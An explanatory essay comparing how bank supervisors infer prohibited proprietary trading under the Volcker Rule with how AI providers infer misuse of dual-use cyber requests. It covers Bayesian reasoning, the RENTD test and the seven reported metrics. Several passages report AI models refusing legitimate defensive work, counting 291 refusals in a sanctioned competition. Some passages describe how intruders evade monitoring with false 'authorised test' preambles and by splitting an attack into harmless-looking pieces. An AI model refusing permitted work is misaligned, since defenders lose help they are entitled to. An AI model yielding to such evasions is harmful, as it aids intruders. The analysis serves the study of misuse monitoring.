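# Inferring prohibited purpose from observable activity: the Volcker Rule and AI misuse monitoring

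## When permitted and prohibited activity look the same

The Volcker Rule, part of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, bars banks from proprietary trading, which means trading with their own money to profit from price movements. Congress passed it after the 2008 financial crisis to restrain risk-taking at institutions that the government might otherwise have to rescue. The Act still allows banks to make markets for their customers, which also involves buying securities with the bank's own money and selling them later, ideally at a higher price. A supervisor enforcing the ban therefore has to work out why a bank bought a security.

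Companies that sell access to AI models face a similar problem. They forbid customers from using a model to break into other people's computers, but they want security professionals to use it to find weaknesses before criminals do. Both groups ask much the same questions. To find harmful use, providers examine requests, outputs and account behaviour, a practice called misuse monitoring. Bank regulators have a long head start on their version of this task, having collected measurements for it since 2014.

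### What a market maker does

A broker finds a buyer for a seller and takes a fee, whereas a market maker buys from the seller immediately and looks for a buyer afterwards. Duffie (2012), in *Market Making Under the Proposed Volcker Rule*, calls this service "immediacy". A fund that wants to sell a large block of corporate bonds today does not know who would bid for them, and the price may fall while it searches. It therefore accepts a slightly lower price from the market maker to sell immediately. A customer who wants to buy quickly pays slightly more, and the market maker earns the difference.

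Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same time, so the market maker must hold inventory. Inventory is the securities and other positions a trading desk holds at a given moment, and a trading desk is the unit within a bank that trades a set of products together. When inventory gets too high or too low, the desk changes the prices it quotes, trades with other dealers, or hedges by taking an offsetting position in something related. Until it does, it risks losing money if prices move against it. In thinly traded markets, the desk may also have to buy securities before customers ask for them, because it cannot count on finding a particular bond on the day a customer wants it.

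Duffie wrote at the request of SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body, and opposed the rule as the agencies had drafted it, so his forecasts of its costs call for some caution. But his account of how market making works is standard. Market making is already proprietary trading in the literal sense, because the desk buys at a known price, sells at an unknown one and, to survive, needs a view of where prices are going. An enforcer who finds risk, profit or a price forecast on a desk's books therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the desk is making markets or doing the trading the rule prohibits.

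The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Proprietary Trading Review* (2020), a study by the UK's bank supervisor, describes two trades in almost the same words except for the motive. In both, a bank's bond desk spots a corporate bond from a small issue that trades more cheaply than the same company's other bonds, and buys it. One desk plans to sell when the price recovers. The other expects clients to want the extra yield and plans to sell to them. The supervisor concluded that the two activities differ only in intent, and perhaps in whether anyone could credibly expect customers to want a position of that size soon. The American legal test relies on the second difference.

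Intent can also be mixed. One regulator told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, about a desk that made markets for clients and also let its traders hold larger positions than client business required when they had a view on the market. GAO's *Proprietary Trading* (2011) treats the excess as potentially proprietary. On such a desk, a single bond order could be partly inventory for clients and partly a bet on the market.

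### Two desks and one profit

Suppose desk A and desk B work at different banks. Each buys corporate bonds with a face value of $100 million from customers for $98 million. Forty days later, each sells the bonds to other customers for $99.5 million. Leaving aside interest and funding costs, each has gained $1.5 million.

During the forty days, desk A was waiting for a buyer, while desk B was waiting for the price to rise. If a customer had offered 98.5 on the tenth day, desk A would have sold and desk B would have refused. No customer made such an offer, so the two desks' trade records are identical. Both desks also bought from customers and sold to customers, so both would pass a check for customers on each side of the trade.

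Evidence of the difference may exist elsewhere, for example in messages between traders, in a log of customer enquiries, or in the pattern of a desk's inventory over hundreds of trades, which the measurements that banks report to regulators can help show. Bankers found the exercise faintly absurd. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, complained in 2012 that a trader would need "a lawyer and a psychiatrist sitting next to you". *Regulating Motivation: A New Perspective on the Volcker Rule*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, opens with his remark.

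The purpose of a trade does not change how much the bank can lose. If the bonds had fallen to 90, each desk would have been down $8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority says the risks of the two activities are similar. Duffie concludes that regulators should stop trying to sort good positions from bad ones and make banks hold enough capital to absorb losses on either. *Regulating Motivation* keeps the goal of the ban but proposes forbidding banks to pay traders out of trading profits, which would remove the reason to bet. Both proposals would remove most of the need to infer why a trader took a position, but the rule Congress chose depends on that inference.

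### A tester and an intruder

Suppose a company hires a penetration tester, who attacks its network with permission and reports what gets through. An intruder also wants to enter the network. Both learn that the company runs a program with a known flaw, and both ask an AI model how an attacker could exploit it. They ask through the API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model and receive its outputs. The provider sees identical words from two accounts, although the tester would use the answer to help the company fix the flaw and the intruder would use it to steal.

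A dual-use request is one whose answer serves both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from someone who means to patch the code or to attack it. Other requests are easier to judge. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, as it stood in July 2026, distinguished work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from "high risk dual use" work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, which also has defensive uses. Anthropic blocked both by default and let defenders apply for an exception only for the dual-use work.

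Purpose matters more in AI misuse monitoring than in bond trading. Desk A's loss would hurt its bank as much as desk B's would, but the tester's exploit does little harm when used with permission. An AI provider therefore cannot follow Duffie and insure against the activity regardless of motive.

A provider could ask people what they want the answer for, but Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, show that this is a weak test. They gave three leading models two requests for identical actions: use a set of cloud credentials to search storage for files that seem to hold passwords, download them, and clear the logs. The requests differed only in the preamble, yet all three models refused one and complied with the other. Such a preamble is easy to write, and Linder and colleagues conclude that nobody can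 reliably deduce a user's true intent from the request alone. They propose that providers judge the request's technical content, including how often legitimate users make such requests. That last criterion still takes intent into account, but statistically, which is probably the only way to do so.

### What a signal is worth

The journalist Mark Pengelly compared the regulators' task to Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a questioner sees only answers and must decide what produced them. Pengelly, in *Finding Volcker rule metrics will be tough, dealers warn*, was writing about banks, but the comparison fits both cases. What can outward conduct reveal about purpose? Bayes' theorem gives an exact answer, most easily in terms of odds:

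$$\frac{P(\text{prohibited}\mid\text{signal})}{P(\text{permitted}\mid\text{signal})}=\frac{P(\text{prohibited})}{P(\text{permitted})}\times\frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{prohibited})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{permitted})}$$

The posterior odds of a prohibited purpose equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the signal. The likelihood ratio is how many times as common the signal is under the prohibited purpose as under the permitted one. If it is equally common under both, the ratio is 1 and the signal doesn't change the odds, however alarming it looks.

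Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in twenty of the desks' positions is a bet, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. A forty-day holding period and a $1.5 million gain are equally common under either purpose, so they don't change the odds. The supervisor then learns that no customer had enquired about these bonds in the month before the purchase. If that is true of 60% of bets and 15% of genuine market-making positions, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the odds rise to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. Even with this useful signal, market-making is still much more likely. A second signal with a ratio of 3 would raise the probability of a bet to about 39%, but only if the two signals are independent given the purpose. Slow-moving inventory and a lack of enquiries tend to occur together on innocent desks too, so multiplying their ratios would count the same evidence twice.

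The base rate is the share of all activity that is prohibited. A false positive is permitted activity that the enforcer flags, and a false negative is prohibited activity that the enforcer misses. When the base rate is low, most of what even a very accurate test flags is permitted, because there is so much more permitted activity to flag by mistake. Axelsson (1999) calculated this effect for software that monitors computers for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a small site that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. The table compares his results with his introductory medical example and a simpler case from a University of Texas lecture, *Intrusion Detection*.

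| Case | Base rate | Real cases flagged | Innocent cases flagged | Likelihood ratio | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical test | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 99 | about 1% |
| Network traffic (lecture) | 1 in 100 | 90% | 10% | 9 | about 8% |
| Log records, cruder alarm | 2 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 2% |
| Log records, finer alarm | 2 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | about 67% |
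| Log records, finer alarm that misses some | 2 in 100,000 | 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 70,000 | about 58% |

The three rows on log records show Axelsson's main point. Missing three in ten intrusive records makes an alarm only slightly less trustworthy, while a hundredfold increase in the false positive rate turns a useful alarm into one that the security officer learns to ignore. Axelsson said his frequencies were assumptions, but the arithmetic does not depend on them.

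For a purpose-based rule the base rate is itself hard to find. GAO could count the gains and losses of 26 desks that the six largest US bank holding companies had set up specifically to trade the firm's own capital. From mid-2006 to the end of 2010 those desks made $15.6 billion in thirteen quarters and lost $15.8 billion in the other five. GAO could not count proprietary trading anywhere else in the banks, because the banks kept no separate records of it. So nobody could say how much of it went on inside market making, which is where a supervisor would most need to know. (People also disagree about how much proprietary trading had to do with the 2008 crisis, as Nester (2018), in *Reconciling the Volcker Rule with the Dodd-Frank Act's Objectives*, recounts.)

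Whether a supervisor should act on a probability of 17% depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Acting makes sense when the posterior odds exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. At odds of 4 to 19, a supervisor should therefore step in only if missing a prohibited bet does more than 4.75 times the harm of a wrongful intervention. False positives lead market makers to stop serving customers, and leave cyber defenders without help from AI. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition, in which every refusal was by construction a false positive, and counted 291 refusals. Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused most often, although defenders use those words routinely. False negatives can also do great harm, since Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction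 of cyberattacks causes most of the damage. A provider may therefore be right to block a request that is probably innocent, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* acknowledges that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

### When people know the measure

A signal's likelihood ratio holds only while people behave as they did when the ratio was estimated, though the discussion so far has treated it as fixed. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart made an observation about monetary policy, now called Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control.

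Suppose supervisors announce that they will question any position older than thirty days. Desk B sells on day 29 and buys a similar bond the next morning. Desk A may keep its position because it has a customer to consider. Before the announcement, a long holding period might have been weak evidence of a bet. Afterwards, desks with something to hide avoid long holding periods, so the likelihood ratio can fall below 1, making a long holding period evidence of innocence.

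People adapt to a rule in different ways, and an enforcer needs to know which way they are adapting. Honest adaptation is a real change in conduct. Desk B may stop betting, which is what the rule was meant to achieve. Desk A may start turning away customers whose bonds would be slow to sell, which is an unwanted effect of the rule. Duffie predicted this second effect in 2012, saying that banks would keep their risk limits low and choose the easiest business, and that individual traders would become timid to protect their careers. Nobody has deceived the supervisor in either case, and if desks become too cautious, the remedy is a better measure or a looser threshold.

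Relabelling changes what an activity is called without changing the activity. *Regulating Motivation* describes how a bank might close its proprietary trading desk and carry on the same trades as market making or hedging. An intruder can similarly begin a request by claiming that it is for an authorised test. Honest testers truthfully make the same claim, so once intruders learn to copy it, the claim's likelihood ratio goes to 1. An enforcer therefore has to examine the bank's inventory or what the requested code would do.

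A suspect can hide a prohibited purpose by manipulating the evidence. A trader on desk B might enter invented customer enquiries in the log. An intruder might break an attack into many small questions that are each harmless to answer, which Linder and colleagues call request segmentation. Examining any single question more closely will not expose the attack, because only the combination is incriminating. The enforcer needs records that the suspect does not control, or a view across many requests.

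Relabelling and concealment can occur on the same form. If desk B's trader files the bonds under "inventory for expected customer demand" because every position has to go under some heading, that is relabelling. It becomes concealment if the trader also makes up the customers, but a supervisor who checks only the heading will see no difference.

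## The Volcker Rule's test of expected customer demand

Section 619 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which contains the Volcker Rule, lets a bank make markets if the activity is "designed not to exceed the reasonably expected near term demands of clients ...". Regulators and banks call this expected demand RENTD. A supervisor can compare the bonds a desk holds with the bonds its customers are likely to want, without relying on how the trader labeled a position or knowing why the trader took it.

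In the statute, "designed" refers to the bank's planning, so a desk that forecast demand sensibly but got it wrong has not necessarily broken the law. "Reasonably expected" bases the limit on a forecast, which the bank has to make and the regulator has to judge. Congress defined neither "near term" nor "customer", and "counterparties" could cover anyone who trades with the bank, including rival dealers. Market making that meets the test is still illegal if it creates a material conflict of interest with customers, exposes the bank to high-risk assets or strategies, or threatens the safety of the bank or the financial system.

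### From the statute to a proposed rule

Congress gave the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of federal financial regulators, six months to study how to put the section into practice. The Council's *Study & Recommendations on Prohibitions on Proprietary Trading* (2011) appeared that January. By then large banks were closing or selling the desks that traded purely for the bank's own profit. Those desks had been easy to identify, but several banks told the Council that some of the traders had moved to jobs such as market making.

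The Council warned that buying ahead of demand could closely resemble speculation, because a trader who expects customers to want a bond usually also expects its price to rise. It thought the difference might still show over time, since a market maker's inventory should follow customer demand more predictably than a speculator's. For thinly traded markets, it suggested checking whether a desk's volumes and risks were in proportion to its customers' past needs. It also suggested risk limits for trading units and a procedure for reviewing breaches. Banks already had risk limits, but they had built them to contain losses, so a small, low-risk speculative trade could stay within them.

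In October 2011 the banking agencies and the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission approved a nearly identical version in January 2012. Under the proposal, a market-making desk would have to quote prices to both buyers and sellers regularly and continuously, and keep within RENTD. It would have to earn most of its revenue from fees and from the gap between its buying and selling prices, and little from increases in the value of its holdings. Traders' pay would have to follow the same principle. The agencies also proposed about twenty measurements to help them check compliance. The revenue condition was hard to apply to bonds that seldom trade. The Council had already warned that nobody can consistently observe the gap between buying and selling prices in such markets, and without knowing that gap, nobody can tell how much of a desk's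 profit came from serving customers.

### Whether anyone could draw the line

Morgan Stanley told the agencies that the line between the two activities "is a difficult one to draw", according to *2011-2012 Developments in Banking Law* (2013). Banks also feared that examiners would test trades one at a time, because the draft referred to individual purchases and sales. A single trading unit can make thousands of trades in a day. One purchase can fill a customer's order, hedge another position and add to inventory, so an examiner may not be able to identify a single purpose for it.

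Duffie also used the example of shares removed from the S&P 500 index. Funds that track the index must sell those shares almost at once. In research Duffie cites, such shares fell about 8% when the removal was announced and another 6% by the day it took effect, but had recovered sixty days later. The more urgently the funds need to sell, the more a market maker that buys from them stands to gain when the price recovers.

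Under the proposal, accepting such a large block would sharply increase a desk's measured risk and, if the trade went well, its profit from price changes. Both increases would look like signs of a bet. Duffie expected cautious traders to quote for only part of what a customer wanted to sell. He also asked whether a trader whose position had turned out "overly profitable" might deliberately take a loss elsewhere to avoid attention. He considered intent "difficult to measure and therefore to regulate".

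Senators Merkley and Levin (2012), who had written section 619, replied that supervisors should look at how fast a desk's inventory turned over and ignore the trader's beliefs. They wrote that whether inventory was in proportion to customer demand "can be fairly easily measured". On their strict reading of the statute, a desk could buy bonds from one customer only if it reasonably expected to sell them to another in the near term. If it expected to hold them for longer, the trade was proprietary even if a customer had asked for it. Desk A in the earlier example, which was waiting for a buyer, would pass only if it had good reason to expect one soon.

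Duffie's own data give the senators some support. A major dealer supplied him with its daily inventory of Apple shares over part of 2010 and 2011, to which he fitted a simple model:

$$X_{t+1}=a+bX_t+Z_t$$

Here $X_t$ is the inventory on day $t$, $a$ is a constant, $Z_t$ is the unexpected change and $b$ is the fraction of an imbalance that remains the next day. Duffie estimated $b$ at 0.80, so the desk worked off about a fifth of any imbalance each day and half of it in about three days ($\ln 0.5/\ln 0.8\approx 3.1$). For a typical investment-grade corporate bond, the half-life was about two weeks. A supervisor can therefore estimate how quickly a genuine market maker works off its imbalances, and the rate differs by market as one would expect. But the data came from one dealer, and Duffie had no speculative desk to compare it with, so they show what normal turnover looks like but not how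 often a bet would look abnormal.

The senators' strongest example was Goldman Sachs's trading in mortgage securities in 2007, much of which the bank described as market making. By June, Goldman had built up $13.9 billion in short positions, which gain when prices fall. A Senate investigation found these far larger than customers' expected demand could justify. The bank also kept one $9 billion short position for six to nine months, and investigators found no evidence that customers' needs explained it. At one point the mortgage department accounted for 54% of the firm's market risk, though it ordinarily produced about 2% of revenue. The size and duration of positions can evidently reveal a very large bet, but the investigators also had Goldman's internal e-mails, and few desks trade so unusually.

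The two sides disagreed just as sharply about how much harm a mistake would do. Merkley and Levin wrote that stopping proprietary trading "necessarily means less trading" by banks, and they wanted banks to give up market making in instruments that trade only "by appointment". Americans for Financial Reform (2012), a coalition of more than 250 groups, wanted to limit market making to instruments with an outside market price. The coalition argued that a bank can easily game the measurements if it both designs a product and supplies its valuation. Hedge funds could take over the business that banks gave up, since they had over $2 trillion in assets, while dealers' corporate bond inventories had peaked at roughly $200 billion.

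Duffie also expected other firms to step in eventually, but he saw this as a risk. Several of the largest US dealers had operated outside the regulated banking sector before 2008, and their failures and near-failures made the crisis worse. The coalition thought smaller traders would be safer because lenders would not expect the government to rescue them. It also found a serious flaw in an industry study of the rule's costs by the consultancy Oliver Wyman. The study applied price effects from the 2007–2009 crisis, when the penalty for illiquid investment-grade bonds was over ten times its earlier level. This flaw undermines the study's estimate but doesn't show that the true cost is small.

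Duffie's preferred alternative, larger capital requirements, also had a weakness. Simon Johnson, in *Liquidity Versus Capital Debate Divides Stanford*, noted that Duffie seemed confident that banks would soon have enough capital. But Duffie admitted that the requirements before the crisis had been clearly insufficient, and he left open whether the new ones would be enough for market making.

Duffie conceded that some speculation would pass as market making under any rule, and the senators conceded that some of the proposed warning signs could be manipulated. Even a crude ceiling on inventory does little harm if other firms can cheaply replace a bank that has become too cautious. Otherwise, the ceiling has to be accurate, and it matters much more whether the senators were right that measurement would be easy.

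### The conditions of the 2013 exemption

The agencies missed Congress's deadline. In an October 2012 press release, *Merkley, Levin* (2012), the senators worried that disagreements among agency staff were delaying the final rule. The agencies adopted the rule in December 2013. They kept RENTD, dropped the separate condition on sources of revenue, and applied the exemption to the activity of a whole trading desk, so examiners did not have to classify every trade.

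To use the exemption, a desk first had to stand ready to trade, which meant being routinely willing to buy and sell its instruments in commercially reasonable amounts and throughout market cycles. A desk that quoted prices only when it wanted to own the bonds would fail this test. The agencies no longer required continuous quotes, which suit shares much better than bonds. In one study that Duffie cites, the average BBB-rated bond traded on only 27% of days. The final wording let a desk adapt to the liquidity of its market, which meant the agencies had rejected the senators' request to exclude instruments that rarely trade.

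The bank then had to design the desk's inventory so that its amount, types and risks did not exceed RENTD on an ongoing basis. Matching the total value of expected demand was not enough, because customers' demand for $50 million of safe, short-dated bonds would not explain an inventory of $50 million of risky, long-dated ones.

The rule required a bank to support its estimate of customer demand with "demonstrable analysis" of past customer demand, current inventory, and market and other factors. A trader's assurance that customers would turn up was not enough. In practice, the bank needed a documented study that risk managers, auditors and supervisors could check. The rule did not prescribe a formula, so a bank could depart from last year's sales if it could show why they were a poor guide.

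From this analysis the bank had to set limits for each desk. They covered the desk's inventory, the instruments it could use to manage risk, its exposure to risk factors such as interest rates, and how long it could hold an instrument. A limit on inventory alone would miss a desk that held few bonds but took a large position on interest rates through derivatives. (The rule dealt with hedging elsewhere in the bank under a separate exemption.)

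A trader had to get approval before making a trade that would exceed a limit. To raise the limit, even temporarily, the bank needed new analysis showing that the increase was consistent with the exemption, and people independent of the desk had to review it. If a desk exceeded a limit, it had to get back under it as promptly as possible. This procedure provided useful evidence because the desk had to give its reasons before anyone knew whether the trade would make money.

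The bank also had to design traders' pay so that it did not reward prohibited proprietary trading. Merkley and Levin had suggested paying traders only after they closed a position, and reducing the pay of those who held positions too long or hedged them loosely. The agencies imposed no particular scheme and did not stop banks from rewarding successful market making, which involves some risk, so a bonus could still depend partly on profits from price changes. Finally, the bank had to run a compliance programme covering all these requirements and hold any dealer registration the law required.

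### Customers and the sixty-day presumption

RENTD depends on who counts as a customer. The 2011 proposal left "customer" undefined, and Americans for Financial Reform feared that a bank might in effect become its own customer. The coalition proposed counting only unaffiliated parties that already had a continuing relationship with the bank or had approached it to start one. The 2013 definition was broader and included any market participant that used the desk's market-making services, even one that only responded to a quoted price.

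The main exception was for other large dealers. A trading desk at another bank with $50 billion or more in trading assets and liabilities did not count as a customer unless the desk trading with it documented why it should, or the two traded anonymously on an exchange or similar venue. Without the exception, two dealers could sell the same $20 million of bonds back and forth every week and each report $20 million of weekly demand, though no investor had wanted the bonds. Dealers could still trade with one another, but they could not automatically use those trades to justify a bigger inventory.

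The sixty-day presumption belongs to an earlier step, which decides whether the ban applies to a position. Section 619 covers trading for a bank's "trading account", which includes positions taken mainly to sell in the near term or to profit from short-term price movements. Under the 2013 rule, regulators presumed that a position was for the trading account if the bank held it for fewer than sixty days, or passed on substantially all of the position's risk within sixty days. The bank could rebut the presumption with evidence of another purpose. If it could not rebut the presumption, it could still rely on an exemption such as market making.

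A short holding period therefore counted against a bank at this step, although under the separate test for market making, quick turnover helped to show that a desk was making markets. Desks A and B both held their bonds for forty days, so the presumption would have covered both and would not have shown which was betting. The presumption made little difference for desks like these, because the ban also covered positions that a registered dealer took in its dealing business and many positions under the capital rules for market risk, however long the bank held them.

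Merkley and Levin thought sixty days was far too short. They noted that hedge funds such as Long-Term Capital Management and Amaranth had collapsed on positions held for longer. They also expected banks to write 90-day or one-year terms into trades that both parties meant to exit much sooner. They asked the agencies to cover positions of up to a year. The agencies kept the sixty-day period and reversed the presumption in 2019.

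### Turning past demand into a limit

A small example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how much the 2013 rule left to the bank. A corporate bond desk looks back over fifty weeks of customer purchases. They averaged $40 million a week and peaked at $110 million:

- In thirty quiet weeks, customers bought $24 million on average.
- In fifteen busier weeks, they bought between $41 million and $75 million, and $55 million on average.
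- In the five busiest weeks, they bought $77 million, $82 million, $88 million, $98 million and $110 million.

In this simplified example, the desk fills its inventory to the limit every Monday, and customers only buy. The bank could base the limit on average weekly demand, on the 90th percentile (the level that covers demand in 90% of weeks) or on the peak.

| Basis of the limit | Limit | Weeks when customers wanted more | Demand the desk could not meet | Bonds left over after an average week |
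|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $40 million | 20 of 50 | 24% | none |
| 90th percentile | $75 million | 5 of 50 | 4% | $35 million |
| Peak | $110 million | none | none | $70 million |

All three limits are based on the same customer history. With the lowest, the desk turns away almost a quarter of the business. With the highest, it turns no one away, but a trader who thinks bonds are about to rise can hold $70 million more than customers will buy in an average week and stay within the limit. If the bonds fell by 10% instead, the loss on that extra inventory would be $7 million. A supervisor who saw only that the desk had stayed within its limit couldn't tell whether it held the bonds for customers or to bet on their price.

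The choice depends on how costly a shortage is compared with a surplus. Inventory theory has a standard result for a shop that must stock up before it knows what customers will want. The shop should cover demand up to the percentile

$$\frac{c_{\text{short}}}{c_{\text{short}}+c_{\text{over}}}$$

where $c_{\text{short}}$ is the cost of lacking a unit that somebody wanted and $c_{\text{over}}$ is the cost of holding one that nobody did. If a shortage is nine times as costly, the answer is the 90th percentile. A bank will reckon these costs by its own profits, while the public also bears some of the risk that the bank fails. Merkley and Levin were right that a supervisor can measure inventory against demand, but the measurement doesn't supply the percentile.

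The meaning of "near term" can matter even more. If the bank argues for measuring customers' demand over the next four weeks, the average alone is $160 million, well above the worst single week. Four weeks may be reasonable for bonds that trade rarely. The bank also has to allow for customers who sell. If some customers sell the desk $35 million of bonds in a week when others buy $40 million, the desk needs much less inventory than it would if customers only bought.

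Past sales are also an imperfect record of demand. Under the $40 million limit, the desk would have sold only $30.4 million a week on average, because it would have run out of inventory in twenty of the fifty weeks. If next year's analysis used completed sales, the limit would fall by about a quarter even though demand had not changed. To avoid this, the desk needs to log the enquiries it could not fill. But that record would be less reliable, because a trader can invent an enquiry more easily than a sale.

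Suppose the bank sets the limit at $75 million, and a pension fund offers to sell the desk $60 million of bonds when it already holds $50 million. The purchase would take the desk to $110 million, so the trader must ask for approval first. At average demand, and with no further purchases, the desk would need almost three weeks to sell everything. The independent reviewer has to decide whether that is soon enough and whether customers are likely to want these particular bonds. If the trader instead wanted to buy the same bonds from another dealer because the price looked low, the inventory would rise by the same amount. The trader would still need to show evidence of customer demand, but no customer would have started the trade.

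## The seven measurements banks had to report

Supervisors cannot read the customer demand study behind every desk's limits or recheck every decision to let a trader exceed one. The 2013 rule therefore required the largest banks to report seven standard figures, called metrics, for each trading desk to help regulators decide which desks to examine more closely. The CFTC (2020), the futures and swaps regulator, reprints the definitions in its regulations as Appendix A of the 2013 rule.

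The 2011 proposal had listed seventeen metrics, or twenty-two if grouped measurements are counted separately. Banks objected to the cost and to some of the metrics themselves. One metric counted the days on which a desk lost money, because a market maker that earns a small margin on many trades should have few such days. Barclays replied that traders would turn customers away to avoid a losing day. Another measured how often a desk lost more than its risk model predicted. Several banks said this tested the model and revealed nothing about the trader's intent. The agencies dropped both, along with the metrics that relied on the gap between buying and selling prices, which is hard to observe in thinly traded markets.

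Banks with at least $50 billion in trading assets and liabilities had to report monthly from mid-2014. Those with at least $10 billion had to report quarterly from 2016. Both groups had to calculate the metrics each trading day for every desk, which the rule defined as the "smallest discrete unit" that trades for the bank. Several banks wanted to report on larger units, arguing that figures for small ones would produce more false positives. The agencies accepted that risk because merging desks could hide the differences between them.

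### Limits, sensitivities and value-at-risk

Three of the metrics describe how much risk a desk is taking. The first, *risk and position limits and usage*, compares the desk's current risk with the most that the bank allows it:

$$\text{usage}=\frac{\text{current exposure}}{\text{limit}}$$

Banks reported the limit and its usage in whatever units they used to manage the desk. The limit shows how much risk the bank's managers think the desk needs to serve its customers, so a breach or a sudden increase gives a supervisor reason to question the bank. Low usage is weak evidence of compliance, because the bank chose the limit.

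*Risk factor sensitivities* show how much a desk would gain or lose if one underlying variable, such as an interest rate, changed and the others stayed the same:

$$S_k=V(x_1,\dots,x_k+\Delta_k,\dots,x_n)-V(x_1,\dots,x_k,\dots,x_n)$$

Here $V$ is the value of the desk's positions, the $x$'s are the variables and $\Delta_k$ is a small change in one of them. Suppose a desk holds bonds worth $98.4 million that lose about 5% of their value when yields rise by one percentage point. If yields rise by a hundredth of a percentage point, the desk loses about $49,000. Banks had to report enough sensitivities to account for most of the expected variation in the value of a desk's holdings. A supervisor could then see what the desk stood to profit from. If a corporate bond desk was most sensitive to the price of oil, its customers' demand for bonds would not explain its positions well.

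*Value-at-risk*, or VaR, estimates the loss a portfolio should not exceed over a set period at a stated level of confidence. Appendix A set the period at one day and the confidence level at 99%, so VaR is the smallest amount for which

$$P(\text{one-day loss}>\text{VaR})\le 0.01$$

*Stressed VaR*, which the appendix counts as part of the same metric, repeats the calculation using market conditions from a period of severe financial stress. If daily changes in the value of the $98.4 million of bonds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4%, VaR is $2.33\times0.004\times98.4$, or about $0.92 million. If stress triples the standard deviation, stressed VaR is about $2.75 million.

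The agencies thought a desk's VaR could look suspicious if it jumped or differed sharply from that of similar desks. But Duffie had pointed out that VaR also jumps when a market maker accepts a large block from a customer. Goldman Sachs told the agencies that VaR could show a desk's size and overall risk but was not particularly indicative of proprietary trading. That seems right, since the calculation uses only the desk's positions and the behaviour of market prices.

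### When a desk makes its money

The fourth metric, *comprehensive profit and loss attribution*, divides each day's profit into three parts:

$$\text{profit}_t=E_t+N_t+R_t$$

$E_t$ is the profit on existing positions, which the desk already held at the end of the previous day. $N_t$ is the profit on that day's trades, and $R_t$ is whatever the bank cannot explain. To find $N_t$, the bank compares the price of each trade with the market price at the close of the same day:

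$$N_t=\sum_i q_i\,(p_i^{\text{close}}-p_i)+\text{net fees}_t$$

In this formula, $p_i$ is the price of trade $i$ and $q_i$ is its quantity, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. The bank also had to break down $E_t$ by risk factor, investigate any large unexplained profit or loss, and report how much the desk's daily profit varied over periods of 30, 60 and 90 days.

A market maker who buys a little below the market price and sells a little above it makes money on the day of each trade, which appears in $N_t$. A trader who bets on prices has to wait for them to move, and that profit appears in $E_t$. The agencies had struggled to define revenue that came from serving customers, so they settled for recording when the revenue arose.

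The method depends on the closing price. Many corporate bonds do not trade every day, so the bank sometimes has to estimate it. Urgent sales, such as those of shares removed from the S&P 500, are also a problem. The closing price is as depressed as the price the market maker paid, so the market maker earns its reward over the following weeks as a gain on existing positions, which is also how the profit on a successful bet appears.

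### Inventory and customers

The last three metrics concern a desk's dealings with customers. *Inventory turnover* measures how much a desk trades compared with how much it holds:

$$\text{turnover}=\frac{\text{total value of purchases and sales during the period}}{\text{value of inventory at the start of the period}}$$

Banks calculated inventory turnover over 30, 60 and 90 days. A desk that holds bonds to sell to customers should have a higher turnover than one waiting for prices to rise, though the normal level varies by market.

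*Inventory aging* is a schedule showing how long the desk has held its positions. For each holding period $d$, the bank adds up the value $v_i$ of all the positions that are $d$ days old:

$$A(d)=\sum_{i:\ \text{age}_i=d}v_i$$

The bank prepares one aging schedule for assets and another for liabilities. If a desk trades most of its inventory every week but leaves one large position untouched for six months, its high turnover will obscure the old position, but the aging schedule will show it.

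The *customer-facing trade ratio* divides a desk's trades with customers by its other trades:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{transactions with customers}}{\text{transactions with non-customers}}$$

Banks calculated the customer-facing trade ratio by number of trades and by value, over 30, 60 and 90 days. The 2011 proposal had required only the number of trades, which would have let a desk offset one very large trade with another dealer by making a few dozen small trades with customers. "Customer" meant the same as in the test of expected demand (RENTD), so anonymous trades on an exchange counted as customer trades. A desk that bought and sold shares on an exchange purely to bet on their price could therefore have reported that it traded only with customers.

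### What the two desks would report

Desks A and B each bought bonds with a face value of $100 million for $98 million and sold them forty days later for $99.5 million, dealing only with customers. Suppose neither desk holds anything else, each has an inventory limit of $120 million, and their banks use the same risk models. The bonds are the ones in the sensitivity and VaR examples above. Their market price closed at $98.40 per $100 of face value on the day of purchase and at $99.20 on the day of sale.

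| Metric | Reading at both desks | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Limit usage | 82% | $98.4 million out of $120 million |
| Sensitivity to yields | loss of about $49,000 | yields rise by 0.01 percentage points |
| VaR and stressed VaR | about $0.92 million and $2.75 million | one day, 99% confidence |
| Profit on the day's trades | $0.7 million | $0.4 million on the purchase, $0.3 million on the sale |
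| Profit on existing positions | $0.8 million | the price rises from 98.4 to 99.2 |
| Turnover after the purchase | 0 over 30 days, 1.01 over 60 days | the only later trade is the $99.5 million sale |
| Aging on day 35 | all inventory is 35 days old | one purchase |
| Customer-facing trade ratio | undefined | no trades with non-customers |

All seven metrics are the same at both desks. The VaR figures would differ if the banks used different models, but not because of the traders' purposes. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1. If one in twenty such positions is a bet, the probability that this one is a bet is still 5% after the supervisor has looked at the metrics.

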